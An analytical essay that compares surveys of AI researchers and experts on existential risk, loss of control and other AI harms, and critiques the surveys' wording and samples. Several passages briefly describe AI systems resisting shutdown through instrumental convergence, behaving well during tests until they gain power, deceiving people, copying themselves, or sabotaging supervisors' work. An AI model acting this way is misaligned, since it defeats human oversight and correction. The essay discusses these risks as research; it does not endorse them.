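Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name a catastrophic risk as their greatest worry. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% and 10%, respectively.

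Both differences make sense, since people who think AGI may never arrive have good reason to find AI companies' claims exaggerated and little reason to fear losing control of AGI. Believing that AGI will come seems almost necessary for naming this kind of worry as the greatest one, but it is far from sufficient, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named something else.

The published percentages, 5% among believers and 1% among non-believers, are hard to reconcile with the other results if they cover both existential risk and alignment. Alignment and control alone came up in 4.0% of all answers. For the total to reach even that figure, nearly 5% of the undecided would have had to name existential risk or alignment, and it would be odd for them to resemble believers so closely. If the percentages cover existential risk alone, the rate among the undecided would only have to be about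 2.4%, which is between the rates of the other two groups. The difference between believers and non-believers has the same direction either way, but its size for alignment is uncertain.

O'Donovan and colleagues also caution that a difference between groups does not show what caused it. Someone who already feared advanced AI might have read more about AGI and come to think it inevitable. Believers in AGI were also more likely to name privacy (5% versus 2%), which has no obvious connection to AGI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

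The question about whether AGI was inevitable did not define AGI or specify a date. A researcher who expected AGI in 200 years could agree that it was inevitable, while one who expected it within five years unless governments banned it could disagree. Asking when respondents expected AGI might have revealed a stronger link with catastrophic concern, because a danger two centuries away is less likely to be a researcher's greatest worry.

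Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Some may have thought AGI would be both very useful and very dangerous, while others may have expected only the benefits. The 5% who named a catastrophic worry could easily have been different people from those who wanted faster development.

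### A greatest worry and a serious one

O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3% as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. They want policymakers to work on harms that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones.

The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers do not consider extinction their greatest worry. It is weaker evidence for the claim about superintelligence, because half of the sample thought AGI was inevitable. AGI need not lead to superintelligence, but someone who expects machines to match people at most intellectual tasks doesn't see AI as an ordinary technology in every respect.

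One objection to their conclusion is that a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of how seriously they take other risks. In the same survey, respondents also ticked possible harms on a closed list taken from a poll of the British public. Tech Brew reported that 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% an increase in cybercrime. Yet only 8.8% named misinformation when asked to write down one worry. About two-thirds of respondents must therefore have considered misinformation a harm of AI but named something else or left the question blank.

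AI researchers who did not name misinformation as their greatest worry may still have been concerned about it, so the 8.8% who did name it cannot be taken as the only ones concerned. The same applies to extinction. RAI UK comes close to overlooking this in its headline, where it asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not".

Scaling up the 3.4% also can't show how many researchers have serious concerns, because the ratio of people who ticked a concern to people who named it may vary between concerns. The ratio was nearly 9 to 1 for misinformation and about 16 to 1 for the use of personal data, if "privacy", at 4.0%, is the matching category. It might be much lower for a worry that a few people hold intensely, since many of those who ticked it would also name it.

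Respondents' optimism leaves the same question open, since people can have high hopes for AI and serious fears about it. Of those surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Only 9% thought the risks were greater.

Many of the optimists wanted some restraint. Four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so at least 27% of all respondents both disagreed and thought the benefits were at least as great as the risks. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

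A different survey of AI experts comes closer to measuring how seriously they take catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.71 on a five-point scale, but academics (3.95) and engineers (3.71) also tended to agree.

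However, respondents could agree that researchers should be concerned without being very worried themselves. In the same survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. They may have thought the danger was real but public warnings exaggerated it. And 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, which correlated strongly with respondents' other views. This fits the UCL finding that people who doubt AGI rarely name catastrophe.

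Knowing researchers' greatest worry is useful for some purposes. A group that wants to recruit AI researchers to work on alignment would learn from the UCL results that most of them worry more about something else. A government deciding which risks to regulate needs other information, such as how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A risk may need regulating even if few people name it as their greatest worry. For example, few people would name a reactor meltdown as their greatest worry about energy, but most would still want nuclear power stations inspected.

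### Changes since the summer of 2024

The survey is also old by AI standards. Tech Brew pointed out in April 2025 that it came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Martin describes how a series of incidents and new warnings from AI researchers have since brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

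In July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It warns of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asks the United States government to support international work on ways to slow development if necessary. The statement describes loss of control in nearly the same terms researchers use when they write about alignment, and it has at least three times as many signatories as there were UCL respondents in the five catastrophic categories combined.

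The signatures are not comparable with the survey, because people chose to sign and the statement does not report how many colleagues read it and declined. A signatory might also name misinformation or job losses if asked for one greatest worry. But the statement shows that concern about control is common enough among people who build frontier systems to attract well over a thousand signatures, which a reader might not expect from the survey's 3.4%.

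In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2024, four in ten opposed the fastest possible development. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a researcher could oppose developing AI as quickly as possible and be content with its present speed.

Some of the 2024 answers would probably be less common now. Hype was named as the greatest worry in 5.1% of them, and a stall in progress in 1.0%, the same share as human disempowerment. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so fewer researchers are likely to fear a stall. They might instead name loss of control or job losses, since the same progress makes both easier to imagine.

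## Specialists asked directly about extinction and severe harm

In 1973 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and note how little detail Michie gave. The quoted passage doesn't include the number who answered the question. Fewer than one in five expected computers to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, so many of those who saw a substantial risk were probably thinking of a distant one.

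"Substantial" can mean a 5% chance to one person and 50% to another, so later pollsters asked for numbers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average answer was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association.

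The overall average was 18%, but 72 of the 170 responses came from the AGI conferences. Weighting the four groups equally would have given an average of 14%. People from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, were also far more likely to reply than the Greek researchers (65% against 10%).

### Three wordings of the extinction question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran a much larger survey in October 2023. Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Almost every respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time limit.

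| Cause | Time limit | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents also answered a more general question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming such machines would exist one day, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

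Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, a difference within the margin of error of about five percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when that share crosses 50%.

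The medians also don't reflect the minority who gave much higher estimates. The mean for the first wording was 16.2%, more than three times the median, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with a different group.

### Putting misinformation first and still fearing extinction

About half of the respondents also answered the rating question on eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. The five that drew the most substantial or extreme concern were:

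- false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people (73%)
- worse economic inequality (71%)

Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. One in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe came seventh, just behind bias. Another, in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions, came tenth. Engineered viruses drew far more concern than this second scenario, so these specialists took the risk of people using AI to cause mass harm more seriously than some forms of loss of control.

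Many of the AI researchers who worried about deepfakes also gave extinction a sizeable chance, which this ranking alone does not show. Grace and colleagues chose at random who would rate the scenarios, so the extinction figures should be about the same in that group as in the whole sample. Even using the lowest of the four shares, 38%, at least 24% of respondents must have both rated false information a substantial or extreme concern and given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

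These two opinions are compatible. Deepfakes already exist, so a researcher can be nearly certain that they will do harm in the next thirty years. The same researcher might think extinction has a 10% chance, perhaps in the next century, and rate it a lesser concern for those thirty years. If Grace and colleagues had asked only for a single greatest worry, that person would probably have named false information, and their concern about existential risk would have gone unrecorded. The same may have happened with some of the researchers behind the 3.4% in the UCL survey.

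Optimists gave similar answers. In total, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. This latter group made up about a third of the whole sample.

Researchers who gave sizeable estimates did not always sympathize with public alarm. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher could believe the public fears the wrong things, such as robots that come to hate people, and still see danger in systems that pursue badly chosen goals.

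### The dispute over the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several researchers' objections in early 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected that respondents had to assume for some of them that high-level machine intelligence would be built.

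Dietterich's second objection applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't mention high-level machine intelligence. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the question that contained it should have produced the highest figures, but it produced the lowest. The comparison is imperfect because respondents reached the extinction questions at the end of the survey, when they may still have had the assumption in mind, and because having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the share for each.

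Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it could do it. Grace and colleagues did name a general cause in one version of the question and a time limit in another. But "inability to control" doesn't specify a chain of events, such as an AI system copying itself to other computers and then shutting down power grids, so two respondents who both answered 5% may have imagined different events.

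Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction and how much was for other outcomes that would leave humanity permanently powerless. The question covered both, and some respondents wrote that they had the other outcomes in mind. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the result.

However, if the question had described a detailed mechanism, respondents would have judged that one story and left out every other route to extinction, and a vivid story might have raised their estimates. Van Erven's objection is a good reason to ask respondents afterwards what they imagined, but a weaker reason to drop the general question.

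O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that researchers have no privileged access to the future. Grace replies that even unreliable forecasts are worth collecting, because governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it, and because the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The second reason holds even if the forecasts are poor, since a researcher who answers 10% may be badly wrong about AI and still report their own opinion honestly.

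People may also write 5% when they mean a far smaller chance. This could explain why lay people's estimates fell so far in Karger and colleagues' study after they saw examples of rare events. Grace answers that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for very small chances, but nobody has tested how seeing the same examples would change AI researchers' estimates.

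A 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, cited by Grace and colleagues, avoids this problem because it didn't ask respondents for percentages. In that survey, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This supports the claim that a large minority of AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, whatever the exact probabilities.

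### Who took part in the AI Impacts survey

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take the survey and suspected that other busy people would do the same, leaving a more junior sample. The researchers' own checks support this. They looked up random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general.

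Among highly cited authors, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% of all respondents who did. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

Mitchell also pointed out that Grace and colleagues had not invited authors from two conferences devoted to AI ethics. This is a more serious limitation, because researchers who study discrimination or surveillance might have rated those harms higher and extinction lower, and checks on the people who were invited cannot show how the uninvited researchers would have answered.

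Grace argues that people worried about extinction had little chance to select themselves into the survey, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The invitation also offered $50. The team had first tested payment on two small groups, and the group offered it responded at a substantially higher rate.

Only 492 people opened the survey and left without answering any questions. If all of them had taken part and given extinction a chance below 10%, the share giving at least 10% under the first wording would have fallen from 47% to about 40%. The unknown views of the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty, even though the response rate was higher than in the UCL survey.

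Grace's best evidence against strong self-selection comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so removing the people most interested in the subject would not have lowered the median. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. Thinking about the risk may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

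One table in the paper suggests a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought more giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought less. But the 71% figure is unreliable, because another table reports a median of 5% among those who had thought more.

Critics also questioned AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from organisations that support effective altruism. That movement aims to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such work was easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. As with Elsevier's sales of AI tools, the funding is a good reason to examine the questions closely, but it is not evidence that the answers are false.

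### A record of views in October 2023

Grace ran another round in 2024 and said its results were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still used the 2023 survey for AI researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence.

AI has since advanced faster than many of the respondents expected. In 2023 they thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. In November 2026, as Williams reported, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although the survey question had specified a solution without further human input. The review reports that even in 2025, a quarter of the experts in another survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

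Faster progress doesn't necessarily make researchers expect worse outcomes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Repeating the survey in late 2026 could therefore produce higher or lower estimates of extinction.

Some evidence suggests researchers have become more cautious about the speed of AI development. In 2023, 35% of those surveyed said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. Sandle's 2026 report found that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI, but its questions and sample differed from those of the 2023 survey.

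### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymized answers and reasons and can revise their own. This helps clear up misunderstandings and makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

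Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they were more specialised than the respondents to the AI Impacts survey. Saeri and colleagues invited some participants directly, while others volunteered. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts.

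The experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge of it, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That threshold is far lower than extinction, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this study could reflect less concern than a 5% chance in the AI Impacts survey.

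Separately, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns over the same five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, and the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The severity ratings assume that organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chosen as a top concern |
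|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21.6% or less |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 21.6% or less |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 21.6% or less |

Respondents chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, followed by power centralisation. Disinformation and influence came third, at 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Each respondent had three choices among 24 risks, so an even spread would have given each risk 12.5%, about half the top risk's share. The published percentages fit 213 people answering, which would mean that first place had 11 more votes than fifth.

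### Where AI pursuing its own goals stands

AI pursuing its own goals ranked outside the top five both for average severity and as a top concern. But experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17%, roughly the same as for competitive dynamics and higher than for false information. Saeri and colleagues report that this estimate fell by 8 points, to 9%, when experts assumed that organisations and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The 17% is the sum of those two figures.

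A risk can have a high chance of catastrophe but a modest average severity. Suppose experts give one risk a 20% chance of being catastrophic (level 5) and an 80% chance of being minor (level 2), and are certain that another will be substantial (level 3). The average severity is 2.6 for the first and 3 for the second, although only the first could kill a million people. Someone trying to prevent the worst outcomes would need to know the chance of catastrophe as well as the average.

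The list also divided fears about loss of control among several risks. Saeri and colleagues' description of dangerous capabilities includes deception, AI systems that spread copies of themselves, and misaligned systems as one possible source of mass harm. Loss of human agency and harmful interactions between AI systems were separate options. An expert who feared that a deceptive AI system would escape human control could reasonably have chosen any of these. The list similarly divided fears about information among false information, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. Merging the categories would therefore raise both loss of control and information risks in the ranking.

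The experts disagreed sharply about misalignment. One wrote, "I don't think we have AI tools that are so advanced", meaning advanced enough to create their own goals. Others thought practical safeguards would reduce the risk only slightly. The five-year limit probably also affected the answers, since someone who expected the danger to arrive in 2035 had little reason to choose misalignment.

### Why overreliance ranked 8th and 20th

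Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th as a top concern but 20th for average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale didn't cover. The two questions also had different respondents, because only the 111 or so experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, while any respondent could choose it as a top concern.

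The scale is a convincing part of the explanation. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and loss of privacy, but the description of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI, unsuitable relationships with it and weaker social ties. An expert worried about millions of lonely people confiding in chatbots would have struggled to express that worry in casualties or dollars, but could easily have chosen overreliance as one of three concerns.

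Overreliance is also familiar to experts, who can see students and colleagues relying on chatbots every day, whereas few have seen an AI system help build a weapon. A harm that seems certain and widespread may concern people more than one that would be far worse but might never happen. This could also help explain why scientists so often mention overreliance in the surveys by *Nature* and the ERC.

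The gap between the two ranks may overstate the difference in opinion. The five highest severity scores were within 0.05 points of one another. If the other scores were nearly as close, a small change in the ratings could have moved overreliance up several places.

### Different specialists, different levels of belief

Estimates vary widely even among people who have thought about the subject. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. None of these percentages represents the views of biologists or chemists. Even the 2% is a poor guide to what a typical biologist thinks, because experts on biological risks study disasters for a living.

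Self-selection can produce much larger differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and was surveyed more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents.

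The effects of question format are more likely to apply to other scientists than AI researchers' estimates are. Chemists may think extinction is much less likely than AI researchers do, or more likely, but they too could rate several harms as serious and have to leave most of them out when asked to choose a few. A survey that asked chemists only for their top concerns would therefore be a poor way to find out how many considered a catastrophe possible.

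## Three explanations for the rarity of loss of control in the answers

Scientists who never mention loss of control may have considered the idea and rejected it, or they may not have come across the arguments for it. They may also think there is some risk but worry more about misinformation, fraud or lost jobs. A scientist who names misinformation as their greatest worry could be in any of these positions. To find out which, a pollster would have to ask directly about loss of control, explain the arguments, and then ask again.

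| Scientist's position | Likely answer to a direct question | Likely effect of hearing the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the risk | It is negligible | Little change |
| Has not met the arguments | It is negligible, or "don't know" | More concern |
| Puts other harms first | It is serious | Little change in their greatest worry |

The table assumes that newcomers would find the arguments at least partly convincing. If they didn't, hearing the arguments would turn unfamiliarity into rejection.

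### Questionnaires that left the subject out

Scientists may not have mentioned loss of control in some surveys because they weren't asked about it. The reported results of the surveys by the ERC, Elsevier and Wiley and of all three *Nature* polls include no question on the subject, so its absence from the answers doesn't necessarily reflect what scientists believe.

The UCL survey is different because O'Donovan and colleagues let AI researchers name any worry, yet existential risk came up in only 3.4% of answers. Nearly all the evidence for choosing between the explanations also comes from AI specialists, so it may not apply to biologists or chemists, who have probably read less about the subject.

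### AI as "normal technology"

Some researchers know the arguments well and reject them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades because they think there are separate limits on how fast researchers can invent methods, companies can turn them into products, and people and organisations can adopt those products. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

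They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. One of their reasons is that organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. Suppose a company told an AI purchasing system never to run out of steel, and it bought a million tonnes. The company would replace it long before anyone let it manage a power grid. This argument works well for clumsy systems, but less well for a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it has more power.

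The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes six of the essay's claims in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that people can control AI without aligning it and that they can give speculative risks a low priority. Much of this disagreement depends on how capable AI will become. Permissions, audits and off switches may be enough if AI systems never greatly surpass the people who supervise them. But if they do, supervisors may be unable to tell good work from sabotage, and the systems' own goals matter much more. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they have little reason to plan for it.

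However, their essay describes the outcome they consider most typical, and they did not try to estimate the probabilities of the alternatives. A researcher could agree with most of it and still give extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues borrowed the phrase "normal technology" to describe how AI researchers see AI, but people can see it that way without thinking it harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

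In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani and restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, which many people who fear loss of control consider the most likely route to it. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat alignment as one of many defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

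Such bottlenecks are more likely to slow AI's benefits than its harms. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but someone can use AI to design a virus without any. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is partly why they want defences that don't depend on the models being aligned. A scientist with their views might therefore tell a pollster that AI poses serious risks without mentioning loss of control.

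Other critics reject the idea of superintelligence more bluntly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the idea to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence on debate a scandal. They discuss the writings that popularised it, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their opinion.

A few essays can't show how many scientists understand the concern about loss of control and reject it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a reason to doubt short timelines, but someone who holds this opinion could still expect a different approach to succeed.

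### Whether researchers know the arguments

The best direct evidence on familiarity comes from Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, some professional contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a higher bar than most definitions set.

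Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. A system that runs a factory and one that searches for new medicines would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to avoid being shut down. Many arguments about loss of control depend on this idea.

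The paper's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true share could be much higher because the 63% includes people who had heard the name.

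Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Specialists often don't know terms from neighbouring fields. About 41% of the same respondents were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool in parts of machine learning. The alignment problem was better known, since only a third had never heard of it or knew nothing beyond the name.

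Researchers who knew the safety concepts tended to be more concerned, but the link was weak. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn off AIs that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the published percentages are consistent with only 26 people knowing the concept that well, 4 of whom agreed.

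Some of those 26 were probably the AI safety researchers Field had invited. The published averages are consistent with there being seven of them, and their average score on the off-switch statement was so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to 21%. The gap with everyone else would shrink from 26 percentage points to 20, which is about what chance alone could produce in groups this small.

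Even a strong link wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, since worried researchers may read more about AI's dangers. Researchers' fields may also contribute to the link, since someone who studies language models probably hears more about alignment than someone who works on medical images, and may also see more behaviour that looks alarming.

Field's survey included an experiment that tests the causal claim more directly. Each respondent rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three texts warned about technology: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, the technologist Bill Joy on several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

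If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, reading the warnings should have had a noticeable effect. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts produced similar reactions. This counts against the strongest version of the unfamiliarity explanation. A weaker version remains possible, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent only a few minutes on an excerpt from a long argument.

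Some written answers also suggest considered disagreement more than ignorance. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another answered that people expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI, when it could come from slow damage to society, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. This person took catastrophe seriously but would not have mentioned loss of control.

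### An evening at Harvard

A longer introduction had a clearer effect on a very different audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

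About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. The ranges are wide, so the median exaggerates the change. The mean rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

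People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who considered themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. This is what one would expect if unfamiliarity kept concern down and an introduction made people more familiar with the subject.

But the answers from before the event don't fit that explanation. People who knew little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as those who knew a lot, so familiarity had no detectable link with concern, unlike in Field's sample. After Soares spoke, the newcomers became more worried than the experts, perhaps because the experts had already heard the arguments and some replies to them.

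The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All but one of the 89 had heard about the subject before. Eight were faculty members or academic researchers, and another 23 worked in scientific fields outside universities. A chemist who thinks the idea is silly probably wouldn't have attended, so the survey can't show how one would react.

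There was also no comparison group that attended a different talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. Some people may have given higher estimates because they felt they were expected to, although the polling was anonymous. The results show that an hour of argument and discussion can increase concern among interested newcomers, but not that it would do so among scientists in general or that the effect would last.

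### High risks and high benefits

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups with similar answers about risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of the scientists were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were positive and 9.5% were sceptical.

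These answers are older than the year of publication may suggest. The survey ran in March and April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, according to Bao (2022), *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier dissertation that used the same survey. The respondents worked at American institutions and had been corresponding authors on papers related to AI. Many came from fields outside AI, such as medicine, biology and the social sciences.

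The dissertation also shows what "high risk" meant. Respondents rated how likely AI was to:

- worsen societal inequalities
- give some people too much power
- threaten personal liberties
- change what it means to be human
- displace workers by automating their jobs

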